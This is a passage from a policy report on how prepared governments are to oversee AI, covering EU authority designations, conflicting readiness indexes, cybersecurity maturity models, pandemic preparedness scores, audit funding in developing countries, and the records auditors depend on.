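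These counts don't all measure the same thing. Spain was on the Commission's list in 2025 because it had created a new supervisory agency, but the Future of Life Institute counted it as incomplete in June 2026 because its notifying authority had only been proposed. Hungary is harder to explain, because the institute found that a government decree had appointed both authorities, but the November report lists it among the six states with none. The total of 11 could therefore be off by one or two.

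Lack of money does not explain the delays, since Austria and Belgium are among the six. Some governments may have chosen to wait. Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the EU's ongoing changes to its AI rules and said she would prefer a single European supervisor, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. A missed deadline can reflect a political preference as well as a lack of capacity.

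A designated authority may still be unable to do the work. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff, money and technical resources, but the counts show only whether a government has named its authorities. Naming existing bodies is easy. All 27 states have listed the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act. Austria listed 19 but has yet to appoint anyone to supervise the AI market.

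The delay has mattered less than it might have. National authorities have been responsible for enforcing the Act's bans and transparency rules against most AI systems since August 2026, but The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Governments that are running late therefore have another year before the most demanding part of enforcement begins.

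The EU record also shows a weakness in the 24-country assessment. The assessment credits France, Germany and Italy with EU laws that apply directly in member states, so all three could score for the same law whether or not they had decided who would enforce it. By June 2026, Italy had designated its authorities, but France and Germany still had only draft legislation to do so.

### Why readiness indexes disagree

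A readiness index goes further than the World Internet Conference did and reduces each country to one number. Its makers choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, usually 0 to 100, and average them. One of the best known is the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. It rates how well a government could use AI in public services. In 2023 its three pillars were government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026) report in *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* that Bangladesh ranked 82nd that year and was relatively strong on government vision but weak on technology.

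Countries' ranking can depend on how an index weights its components. Suppose one country scores 80 for government, 30 for technology and 40 for data, and another scores 50, 60 and 55. With equal weights, the second country leads by 55 to 50. If government counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the first leads by 57.5 to 53.75.

The 2025 edition of the AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation Index) uses 43 indicators to score 40 countries on their AI development and on the environment, instruments and effectiveness of their governance. Zeng Yi leads both this index and the 24-country assessment, and the two share several authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

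In UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a government and UNESCO jointly examine the country's laws, society, education and infrastructure. The result is a set of recommendations, which gives a ministry more to act on than a rank does. But Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, points out that countries become harder to compare as a method fits local conditions more closely.

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, compared seven indexes. Some of the ranks differ widely.

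| Index (countries covered) | United States | China | Estonia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2023 (183) | 1 | 23 | 21 | 45 |
| IMF AI Preparedness (191) | 3 | 29 | 5 | 65 |
| Tortoise Global AI Index (83) | 1 | 2 | 32 | 10 |
| AGILE (40) | 2 | 1 | Not covered | 34 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (138) | 5 | 32 | 6 | 25 |

Levy Yeyati's 2025 paper gives two average correlations for leading indexes. The average is 47% for the first five, from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Tortoise, Stanford and the OECD, and falls to 33% for all seven when AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI are added. These averages are often repeated as a single figure of 33–47% for all seven indexes, including in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) and in the abstract of *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a later version of Levy Yeyati's paper, published by the Inter-American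 Development Bank.

A correlation of 1 (or 100%) means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one index that the other accounts for, so 0.47 corresponds to about 22% and 0.33 to about 11%. The two added indexes must agree with the rest very little. Five indexes form 10 pairs and seven form 21, so the 11 new pairs have an average of only about 0.20:

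(21 × 0.33 − 10 × 0.47) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.20

Some pairs of indexes agree more closely than the averages suggest. The Oxford Insights and IMF indexes correlate at 0.93, and Tortoise and Stanford at 0.88, whereas Tortoise and the OECD correlate at only 0.05. The first pair appears to measure how well the state functions, and the second the strength of the AI industry and its research. Much of the disagreement is therefore legitimate, because a country can be good at one and poor at the other.

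Some of the disagreement also comes from the comparison itself. Stanford's index covers only 36 countries and the OECD's 44, and correlations tend to be lower among similar countries than worldwide. The editions also range from 2023 to 2025. But the indexes disagree even on components with similar names. Measures of innovation and research have an average correlation of 0.58. On governance, the subject that matters most here, the Oxford Insights and IMF scores correlate at 0.85, but AGILE's score for governance effectiveness correlates at only 0.16 with Oxford Insights' score for governance and ethics.

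For a government that wants to know whether it can use safety findings, what an index measures matters more than how precise it is. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes the Oxford Insights and IMF indexes as measures of AI development and adoption, and the Global Index on Responsible AI as a measure of governance. A country could rank near the top of a development and adoption index because its ministries adopt AI quickly, which increases the number of systems that need auditing.

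Levy Yeyati also warns that governments "invest for the index". One aim of Saudi Arabia's strategy is to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. Several Latin American countries have published strategies, often in English, with almost no budget to carry them out. Levy Yeyati calls the evidence that they did this to gain visibility anecdotal. A published strategy is one of the easiest things to produce for show because it is so easy to count in an index.

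### A maturity model from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity specialists have been grading governments for longer. The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre developed the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, and the centre and its partners have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries. It covers five dimensions:

- cybersecurity policy and strategy
- cyber culture and society
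- education, training and skills
- legal and regulatory frameworks
- standards, organisations and technologies

Each dimension breaks down into factors, and each factor into aspects. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then place each aspect at one of five stages: start-up, formative, established, strategic or dynamic. A country at the start-up stage has little or nothing in place, while one at the dynamic stage can adapt quickly as threats change. A government can use the results to see which areas lag, and donors use them to decide what to fund.

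Albayaydh and Flechais, who have both worked on such assessments, argue that the model scores institutions rather than the protection people get from them. A country moves up a stage by passing a data protection law, even if nobody enforces it or knows about it. A national awareness campaign counts as progress regardless of how many people it reaches. They use the term "last-mile governance gap" for the difference between the institutions on paper and what households experience. Their main example is Jordan, where fieldwork on internet-connected home devices found that visitors and other household members often did not know the devices were recording them, and had no practical way to complain.

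They also read 15 published country reports, from Bhutan and the Gambia to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Fourteen described clear gaps in what ordinary users knew about online risks, and the other did so in part. Twelve described reporting channels that were little used, hard to reach or fragmented. Even in Switzerland, users could struggle to work out which authority to tell about an incident. No report covered who within a household controlled a device and who was merely subject to it.

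This check is suggestive but not rigorous. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the reports were coded. The main text describes a first pass with AI assistance and no independent second coder, while an appendix rules out AI for coding and mentions an independent coder. The paper counts nine reports with affordability problems, but its table marks seven. The fieldwork is also about home devices, a very different setting from a ministry using a model evaluation.

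The 15 reports also offer some support for the model, because assessors recorded that people were confused and that reporting channels did not work. Kosovo's 2019 report, for instance, recorded that the data protection authority did not have enough resources for its job. Much of what a careful reader needs was therefore in the text, but a funder who looks only at the stage would miss it.

A broader defence, which Albayaydh and Flechais accept, is that the model's designers built it to guide national planning. Officials and regulators are the people who know whether a strategy has a budget or whether two agencies have the same job, and a few days of workshops cost far less than a household survey. A country also needs to know whether it has an incident team before it asks how well that team serves villagers. On this view, the model works well for planning, and the mistake is to treat a stage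 as a measure of safety.

The same defence and warning apply to the 24-country assessment. An indicator that records whether a government has a channel for reporting AI incidents does not measure how quickly staff read and test what arrives there.

### What pandemic scores predicted

Health researchers have been able to test whether such scores predict anything. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, using 140 questions and, like the 24-country AI assessment, only public information. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. COVID-19 began to spread within months, and both countries recorded some of the highest death tolls among rich countries.

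Early studies found little sign that the index predicted how well countries would handle the virus. In 2020, Haider and colleagues reported in *Epidemiology & Infection* that scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected the virus or with how many people died. Abbey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about OECD countries in *PLOS ONE*. Aitken and colleagues found in the *Journal of Infection* that countries rated as better prepared tended to suffer more.

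A result like that can appear even if preparedness saves lives. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die of COVID-19. These countries also tend to test more people and record deaths more completely. A comparison of two invented countries shows how much these differences can matter.

| Per million people | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
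|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 95% | 20% |
| Recorded deaths | 1,900 | 200 |
| Deaths expected for a population of that age | 2,500 | 500 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The well-prepared country looks nearly ten times worse than the other on recorded deaths, and twice as bad when all deaths are counted. When the comparison is also adjusted for age, it did 2.5 times better.

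Ledesma and colleagues made both corrections in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, whether or not anyone had attributed them to the virus. They then compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure, and adjusted for income. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality.

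This only partly supports the index, because the result did not hold when the team switched to excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, and some of the researchers had helped to produce the index. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators also adjusted for age and other differences, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people had a clearer association with lower infection rates. The evidence now leans towards a modest protective effect, but the finding depends on how researchers estimate deaths.

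### A test for AI scores

No AI readiness score has had a comparable test. The early studies of the health index were misleading, so what happened to the United States and Britain in 2020 is not a good reason to dismiss AI readiness scores. However, a high score does not guarantee that a government will cope. The health index at least had a common outcome to predict, and researchers still needed about three years and a difficult set of corrections to find a protective effect.

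Comparing AI scores with the number of recorded AI incidents would repeat the early mistakes. Countries that use more AI have more opportunities for incidents, much as older countries had more people at risk. Countries that require reporting will also record more of their incidents. If Australia passes its planned law, its incident count will probably rise just as its capacity improves, and a simple comparison would make the law appear to cause incidents.

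Outcomes inside government would make a better test. Researchers could measure how many hours pass before a specialist reads a warning, or what share of audit findings lead to a confirmed correction within a year. They could measure some outcomes without the government's cooperation. New York State's auditors tested the city's complaints hotline by calling it. Albayaydh and Flechais suggest a similar test for complaints about connected devices, with testers posing as ordinary users. An international body could send the same simulated incident report to the contact point of every country that agreed to take part, and time the response.

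Such a drill would test whether a warning reaches someone who understands it. It would reveal less about whether a minister would then restrict a popular product. That decision may depend on something the indexes leave out, just as pandemic outcomes seem to have depended on trust.

The small sample is also an obstacle. With only 24 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true correlation between an indicator and performance were 0.3, a study of that size would detect it only about three times in ten. A fair test would need many more countries, especially poorer ones, or repeated drills in the same countries over several years.

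## Do strong institutions have to come first?

Governments that score badly on most measures of readiness have to decide where to start. One view is that they should first build general institutions, such as a funded regulator, usable government data and a trained civil service, and add AI safety work once these can support it. The opposite view is that they should start evaluating AI systems now, and that the institutions will develop as they do this work.

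### Form without function

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) ask how governments can remain unable to carry out basic tasks after decades of reform and billions of dollars in foreign aid. They describe two mechanisms that let this failure persist.

Isomorphic mimicry means copying the outward form of a successful institution without its function. A ministry can win support by getting results or by resembling ministries elsewhere that get them. Resembling them is quicker, and donors often reward it because they can easily count new laws and training sessions. A ministry that has satisfied its donors this way has little reason to risk trying something that might work better.

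In the Solomon Islands, an international mission to restore order after violence in the early 2000s built a modern courthouse and jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while the backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique reformed its budget system so thoroughly that it outscored every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on donors' criteria. But it averaged a B for changes to laws and procedures and a C for how officials carried them out. Ministry officials complained that the system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

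The other mechanism is premature load bearing, which means giving a new institution tasks so demanding that it fails before it can develop the ability to do them. Suppose a new AI regulator has 12 officials who each work 220 days a year, and a law requires it to review 300 high-risk systems. If a careful review takes 60 working days, the officials need 18,000 working days, or nearly seven years. If they spend one day on each system, they can finish in five weeks. A regulator with a legal deadline will probably choose the one-day reviews. Companies then learn that nobody reads their submissions closely, and the officials never get practice at careful reviews.

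Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how slowly state capability grows. On a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, 60 years after independence. Even if it had started at 1, it had gained only 0.025 points a year, and at that pace it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. On average across three indicators, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years to reach that level, and the next 15 would need 209.

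These are extrapolations, not forecasts, because a country's pace can change. Still, a government that took "institutions first" literally and postponed AI safety work until it had a highly capable state might wait centuries to begin.

### Four countries with missing offices

In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) make a similar argument about AI. Both are former civil servants from Bangladesh. They describe a national AI policy there that proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Meanwhile, major government databases cannot exchange data. New public bodies in Bangladesh usually start with officials on loan from other ministries. Chowdhury and Das expect one of the proposed bodies to open with about a dozen such officials, most of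 whom would know nothing about machine learning.

They found similar gaps in three other countries. Some of the details have changed since they wrote in April 2026.

| Country | Chowdhury and Das, April 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | A policy proposing seven regulatory bodies | Government still formulating a policy in July |
| Rwanda | A $76.5 million plan with $1.2 million raised by 2023, and no Responsible AI Office | A National AI Agency approved in June, with three senior officials appointed in October |
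| Ghana | No Responsible AI Office, although the strategy promised one | A Responsible AI Authority due within a year of the strategy's implementation |
| Indonesia | No AI Ethics Council, although the 2020 strategy called for one | Two presidential regulations on AI still unsigned in November |

Bangladesh has not created the seven proposed bodies, so the warning about overload is a forecast, though a plausible one. Experts told the newspaper Naya Diganta (2026) that the country badly lacks the institutions and trained staff to carry out an AI policy. An interim government published the policy in January as a draft for public comment, according to the Bangladeshi news site Jago News (2026). By July a new government was in office, and *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (BSS, 2026) reported that its technology minister told a conference in Shanghai that the country was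 still working on a national policy. Another newspaper, Ajker Patrika (2026), added that the government was also preparing rules for AI in the public sector. The new government can still decide to create fewer bodies.

In 2023, the year the government approved its five-year plan, Rwanda had $1.2 million in funding, less than 2% of the $76.5 million it needed. The 2023 figure is weak evidence of how much the country has raised since. By June 2026, funding for Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub had reached about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million), according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). That money is for spreading the use of AI, which is easier to fund than checking it.

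The new Rwandan agency has a similar emphasis. Its mandate includes ethics and safety, but the five problems that the technology minister, Paula Ingabire, listed for it to solve were slow implementation and shortages of data, computing power, talent and investment. The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* also quotes her saying that "readiness is not the same as delivery". The three officials appointed in October are in charge of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica.

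It is unclear what the agency replaces. iAfrica reports that it takes over from an AI Office inside the technology ministry, but Chowdhury and Das wrote that the Responsible AI Office had yet to open. These may be different offices, or a small unit may have done some of the work without the promised office opening.

Staff may be harder to find than money. In a June opinion piece on allAfrica, a writer who helps run a software company noted that the agency had no public budget, timeline or staffing plan. The writer had once listed everyone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. There were only two people on the list, both busy for the rest of that year.

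The Government of Ghana's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises an independent, well-resourced Responsible AI Authority, which does not yet exist. MyJoyOnline reports that the Authority should be set up within the first year of implementation, with the country's Data Protection Commission hosting it at first. Whether it is late depends on when that year began. Chowdhury and Das date the strategy's launch to October 2023. But President John Mahama formally launched it on 24 April 2026, five days before their article appeared, according to the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *Ghana launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026). If the year began with the formal launch, the deadline is April 2027.

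The government's spending plans are less encouraging. Citi Newsroom (2026) reports $250 million for a national computing centre and $20 million for carrying out the strategy in the short and medium term. The Authority will presumably have to share the $20 million with many other projects.

Indonesia has the clearest record of delay. The government planned to issue its AI framework by mid-2025, then in early 2026, then by the end of 2026. In September, The Jakarta Post's *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) described both draft regulations as finished and awaiting the president's signature. They were still unsigned in late November, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia must utilize existing laws as it waits national AI framework* (2026).

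That article quotes Dedy Permadi, a lecturer and former ministry official, who argues that Indonesia can use existing laws in the meantime. He suggests using the law on electronic information against AI-generated pornography and the data protection law against the theft or misuse of personal information. This is a reasonable way to deal with such abuses, but neither law, used this way, would require an agency to check whether its own software was accurate. The unsigned regulation might do more. Mondaq's *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* says the draft treats AI that significantly affects health, jobs or essential public services as high-risk, and suggests that such systems may need bias testing and incident response procedures.

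This evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Chowdhury and Das's article. The four governments have been slow to create offices they announced, but their documents are mostly strategies, policies and drafts. None of the evidence concerns an AI law that a government passed and then tried and failed to enforce.

Experience in data protection, a related field, suggests that such delays need not be permanent. Of the African Union's 55 members, 44 have data protection laws, and 38 of those have an operating regulator, though some of these regulators may be weak. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, gives these figures in MyJoyOnline's *Data Protection boss calls for connected regulators to tackle big tech power* (2026). He also cites Nigeria's action against Meta and Kenya's against Worldcoin as evidence that African regulators can enforce rules on large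 technology companies.

### Four prerequisites

Chowdhury and Das want four commitments to come first:

- government databases that can exchange data
- one well-funded regulator with real authority
- training for civil servants before their departments deploy AI
- a focus on two or three sectors instead of the whole economy

They also write that developing countries should not wait, because people are already suffering from biased credit decisions, deepfakes and facial recognition without legal authority. This is consistent with the list if the four commitments are conditions only for a comprehensive law. The second and fourth commitments would reduce the work required, by replacing seven bodies with one and covering a few sectors instead of the whole economy.

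The other two, linked databases and training before deployment, are harder to treat as conditions. Linking all of a government's databases could take many years, but an auditor who examines one system needs only that system's records and a way to find out what happened to the people in them. For systems already in use, it is too late to train officials before deployment, and the officials who depend on those systems probably need the training most.

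Oversight can fail even in rich countries with strong institutions. New York City and Australia have well-funded public bodies and many trained officials, yet New York's consumer department overlooked most of the potential problems in hiring audits, and Australia's Medicare agency left a warning about its own website unopened for a day and a half. Chowdhury and Das note that even EU members have struggled to appoint AI authorities on time. They use this to warn poorer countries against copying the EU, but it is also a reason not to wait. If most of the EU's 27 governments are not ready, a poor country that postpones everything until its foundations are complete may never begin.

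### Thirteen assessments

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue for the reverse order. They see the shortage of AI audits in Africa, Asia and Latin America as fundamentally a funding problem, because people develop auditing skills when somebody pays for audits. As evidence that the work is possible without strong institutions, they describe thirteen assessments that their organisation, Eticas, did from 2022 to 2026 with FAIR Forward, an initiative of the German development agency GIZ.

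Three of the systems were in Uganda, three in Kenya, two in Ghana, two in India, and one each in Indonesia and Rwanda. The thirteenth gave farming advice in both Kenya and India. Four of the assessments therefore took place in countries where Chowdhury and Das found the promised AI office missing.

Each assessment started with a survey and a scoping call. The developers shared documents, code, training data and models, and reviewed them in detail with Eticas and local experts in the relevant field. The assessors looked at five kinds of risk: bias, privacy, reliability, governance, and security and misuse. They then wrote a report on the risks with proposed remedies, and followed up on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard avoid calling these assessments audits because they were lighter and adapted to GIZ's needs.

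The assessors found something worth fixing in every system.

| System | What the assessment found or recommended |
|---|---|
| Coffee yield estimates, Uganda | Balance men and women in the training data, and remove farmers' identities before any public release |
| Landslide warnings, Rwanda | Add population and construction data, so that the risk maps keep up with where people live and build |
| Crop maps, Telangana (India) | Make the model cope with poor photographs, and standardise the surveys that farmers fill in |
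| Farming advice, Kenya and India | No structured defence against hidden instructions that manipulate the model, and no plan for AI incidents |

Most of the systems were at an early stage, when such problems are easier to fix. For example, rebalancing a dataset takes much less effort before a model is built on it and thousands of farmers use the results.

It is much less clear what changed afterwards. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the assessments helped the teams take concrete action, but don't report how many recommendations any team carried out. They also admit that teams got no reward for carrying them out, such as a certificate, an advantage in bidding for government contracts or easier access to funding.

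The assessments also did not cover the hardest cases. The teams took part willingly, and the agency supporting their projects had arranged the assessments. Unlike the Latin American child-welfare model, none of the thirteen systems scored individuals for the state. The reports went to developers who could change their own product, so the assessments did not test whether a regulator could understand a report or make an unwilling ministry act on it.

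### Making evaluation a condition of money

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want to make these occasional assessments routine through the institutions that pay for AI in poorer countries. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in international development is $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's rules on environmental and social safeguards do not mention AI. Governments also spend little on oversight. Brazil, for example, allocates less than 0.5% of its $4.25 billion national AI plan to it.

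Their proposal has five parts, which could also go into a loan, a procurement contract or a national budget:

1. Require independent evaluation from design through deployment, with more of it for systems that have more power over people, and pay for it from the deployment budget.
2. Evaluate what happens to people, not just how the model performs, and involve local experts and communities.
3. Add AI risks to the checks that funders already make on applicants and on the results of their programmes.
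4. Put publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress.
5. Pay for test materials and other tools that anyone can reuse and that do not depend on one company's model.

The money needed is modest. If funders set aside 2% of the estimated total, they would have $7–12 million a year. At an assumed $100,000 per audit, that would pay for 70 to 120 audits a year. Fewer than twenty audits and assessments have been published in the past decade.

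The main historical evidence for the proposal comes from medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began to refuse to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registrations at the main American registry tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded trials on heart disease, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed, but the fall suggests that researchers had previously been choosing which results to emphasise. The editors had no legal authority, but they controlled access to publication, which researchers wanted, just as funders control access to funding.

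A funder's condition could also encourage isomorphic mimicry. If a ministry needs an audit to receive its next payment, the easiest way to comply is to hire a friendly auditor and file the report. Pritchett and colleagues describe a related problem, cocooning, in which donors protect a project from the weak state around it by running it through a separate system. A donor can complete many successful projects this way while the public service never improves. The thirteen assessments had some of these features, since a foreign agency supported them and a foreign organisation led them, but Eticas published its method for others to use.

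Pritchett and colleagues suggest an alternative, Cash on Delivery aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target and the donor pays for verified progress, however the government achieves it. In AI, a funder might pay a health ministry for each serious audit finding that an outside checker confirms the ministry has fixed. The target should not be the number of findings, which would reward bad systems, or the number of audits, which would reward paperwork.

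Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* objects that even with such incentives, the worst-governed countries might be unable to improve faster and would then lose aid, leaving the least for the countries in greatest need. A funder could reduce this risk by withholding only the money for expanding the AI system. The hospital would keep its budget, but the software that failed its audit would not spread to other hospitals.

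### Does the shortage of audits prove anything?

The scarcity of audits is not a reason to prefer either theory, since both predict it. If institutions must come first, audits are rare because weak states cannot order or use them. If funded demand comes first, they are rare because nobody pays for them.

Funding seems to be enough to get an audit done without strong institutions, but not to ensure that anyone uses it. Evaluators were paid to carry out the thirteen assessments and the child-welfare audit, and they found important problems each time, although there was no AI regulator. But the child-welfare report remains unreleased, and nobody outside the ministry knows whether officials acted on it.

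Galdon Clavell and Magaard discuss two kinds of capacity, which can make their paper look contradictory. They deny that the problem is at root one of capacity, by which they mean the capacity to produce evaluations, which a funder can buy. When they later call state capacity the "binding constraint", they mean the institutions that have to respond. A model that predicts landslides, for example, helps only if the state can get the warning to the village and rescue people there. In several of their engagements, the most important findings concerned this chain of delivery, not the model.

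Suppose a country gets two audits a year, each with ten serious findings, and its ministries fix 10% of the findings, or two a year. If funders pay for ten audits a year and nothing else changes, the ministries will fix ten. If the ministries instead learn to fix half the findings from two audits, they will also fix ten. Doing both gives 50 fixes. Each investment is worth more when somebody has made the other, so it is a mistake to finish one before starting the other.

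The paper comes from the nonprofit arm of Eticas, whose commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The authors therefore have a financial interest in the argument about demand for audits, which is a reason to want independent evidence that audits lead to improvements. Their remarks on state capacity are more persuasive because they serve that interest less, implying that a client could buy an excellent audit and get little from it.

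### Who learns from the work

Funding for audits could also strengthen institutions indirectly. Cohen and Levinthal argue that doing related work helps an organization use outside knowledge. This is the best theoretical argument for starting early, but it applies only to whoever does the work.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard explain that projects like the thirteen assessments are cheap for Eticas because it has learned where to look from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. Most of that experience stays with Eticas. The developers and local experts who took part presumably learned something, but a health ministry that receives a finished report has not gained experience from doing the work.

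In the earlier example of the two agencies, an agency that had done one unit of related work could use 9.5% of an outside report. By the same formula, an agency that had done five units could use 39%. If the first agency paid a consultant to do the other four units, it would have more to read but could still use only 9.5% of it. The numbers are only illustrative, but they are a reason for funders to add a sixth condition, that ministry officials do part of each audit. Officials could trace what happened to a sample of the people scored, which requires knowledge of local records more than advanced statistics. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want people in the regions concerned to develop and keep these skills, but hiring a local audit firm would achieve that without any official learning anything.

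Practice also teaches little if the task is far too large. The 12 officials who had to review 300 systems in the example above would mostly be approving forms without much scrutiny. Two careful reviews would probably teach them more than 300 hurried ones. The ideas of learning by doing and premature load bearing are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on the size of the first task.

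### Starting from one problem

The research on isomorphic mimicry recommends starting with something small, using a method called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), although people sometimes cite this research as a reason to delay new programmes. *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2013) sets out the method's first two principles, which are to work on performance problems that local people have chosen and to let them experiment instead of following a fixed design. An earlier version of the paper (2012) adds quick feedback, so that people learn during the work and not from an evaluation years later, and the involvement of many groups instead of a few outside experts.

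A government might apply this to a landslide warning system. Suppose district officials complain that warnings arrive too late. The disaster agency sends a test warning to ten villages and records when it reaches each one. The warning takes nine hours on average, including seven hours in which a regional office waits for a signature. The agency lets district officers forward the next warning themselves and repeats the test a month later. It also checks whether the system's model missed any recent landslides. If it did, the agency asks the developer why, and by then some of its officials have a practical reason to understand the answer.

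This exercise would improve public safety even if the country never had an AI regulator. It would also create some of what a regulator needs, including test records, people who know how the system fails, and a manager who has changed a procedure because of a finding. A national impact assessment law might produce none of these for years.

Problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA) itself requires officials to have some freedom to experiment. In many civil services, an official who departs from procedure risks punishment if the experiment fails and gains little if it works. Accountability India argues that PDIA's success in India will be limited unless junior officials have more say in policy and the incentives around trial and error change. A minister can probably grant that freedom for one project, but changing the incentives of a whole civil service is much harder.

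The approach may also stay small. Pritchett and colleagues themselves criticise local development projects that achieve good results but leave the wider system unchanged. One well-run landslide project will not protect people from a biased lender, so the government eventually has to apply what it has learned to organisations that never volunteered.

### What a weak state can start now

Pritchett and colleagues accept that some solutions, such as a cheap vaccine, work almost anywhere and that countries should copy them. Copying fails mainly when the result depends on many officials using their judgement. AI safety work includes both kinds of task, so whether institutions must come first depends on the task.

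| Task | What it needs | Without courts, steady budgets or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| List the government's AI systems | An instruction from the centre and one or two staff | Works, but agencies may leave systems out |
| Run a contact point for incidents | A phone, a mailbox and a rota | Works for incidents that somebody chooses to report |
| Audit one public system | A willing ministry, outside money and records of outcomes | Works if the ministry agrees in advance to publish and reply |
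| Set conditions on new purchases | An official who can refuse a purchase or hold back payment | Works for many new systems, but not for old ones |
| Review every high-risk system | Many trained reviewers, year after year | Turns into paperwork |
| Make companies report incidents | Inspectors, and penalties that companies expect to pay | Careful companies report and careless ones do not |
| Correct wrong decisions about individuals | A court or ombudsman that can overrule the agency | Depends on the agency's goodwill |
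| Restrict a private company's system | Legal authority that the company cannot safely ignore | The company may carry on |

In the first four tasks, the government is mostly organising itself or spending its own money. The other four require it to overrule somebody who resists, or to make many careful judgements. Weak courts and uncertain budgets matter much more for those four.

A small team could manage the first three tasks. Three officials working 220 days a year have 660 days between them. If the list takes 100 days, the contact point 200 and their share of one audit 200, they have 160 left to check whether the ministry has fixed anything. Reviewing 300 systems would take 27 times the team's 660 days.

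Ghana has begun something like the fourth task without waiting for its new Authority. In October 2026 the government announced that the existing National Information Technology Agency would lead a central technical review of all AI systems that public bodies acquire. MyJoyOnline's *Ghana to review all public-sector AI acquisitions under new directive* lists the requirements as interoperability, data protection, cybersecurity, sustainability and the transfer of skills to local staff. These do not include accuracy or bias, so a system could pass the review and still score people wrongly. The government could add those tests later, and even without them the review should gradually produce a list of new systems.

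The Data Protection Commission, which is due to host the Authority, also seems to be getting busier. Its regulatory activity rose by 51.5% in the first half of 2026, according to the minister responsible in MyJoyOnline's *Data Protection Commission records sharp rise in regulatory activity* (2026). That could mean it is growing stronger, or that it will have little time for AI. The figure doesn't measure how many violations companies have corrected.

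Starting with small tasks does little for people harmed by private companies. A list of government systems will not help someone whose bank rejected a loan because of a faulty score, or a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. Existing laws may help some of them, as Dedy argues for Indonesia, but many will have no remedy until courts and regulators improve. Chowdhury and Das warn that rules without enforcement mislead citizens into thinking they are protected. A government should therefore not describe a list and a phone number as a regulatory system.

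Small tasks can also turn into mimicry, but people outside the government can check for this fairly easily. They could call the contact point every few months, or compare the list of systems with recent procurement notices. If nobody answers the calls, the government should fix the staff rota before it passes a law requiring companies to use the contact point.

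## Does the capacity build on existing digital infrastructure?

Even a simple list of the government's AI systems depends on records that somebody has kept. Many governments hope to build AI oversight on their digital public infrastructure and on the organisations that run or protect it. People who say this is possible may be making any of three claims:

- AI oversight technically needs digital systems, such as registries, logs and data exchange.
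- AI oversight can grow out of existing digital organisations, such as CERTs, data protection authorities and digital agencies.
- Countries that are good at digital government tend to be good at AI oversight.

Each claim could be true without the others. A country might keep excellent logs that nobody in its computer emergency response team can interpret. And if digitally advanced countries oversee AI well, the reason may be their wealth rather than their digital infrastructure.

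### What an auditor takes from the records

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a benefits agency's software wrongly stops payments to families. The auditor would use several kinds of record.

| Record | What the auditor takes from it | What is hard or impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI systems | Who runs the software, who supplied it and what it decides | Choosing what to audit by risk |
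| Decision log | The data, software version and score behind each decision, and what the official then did | Explaining why a particular family lost its payment |
| Population registry | Ages, deaths and who lives with whom | Checking whether the software used correct facts |
| Appeal and case records | Which decisions turned out to be wrong | Calculating error rates |
| Data exchange with a common identifier | A match between the same family's records in different agencies | Following thousands of families through the process |

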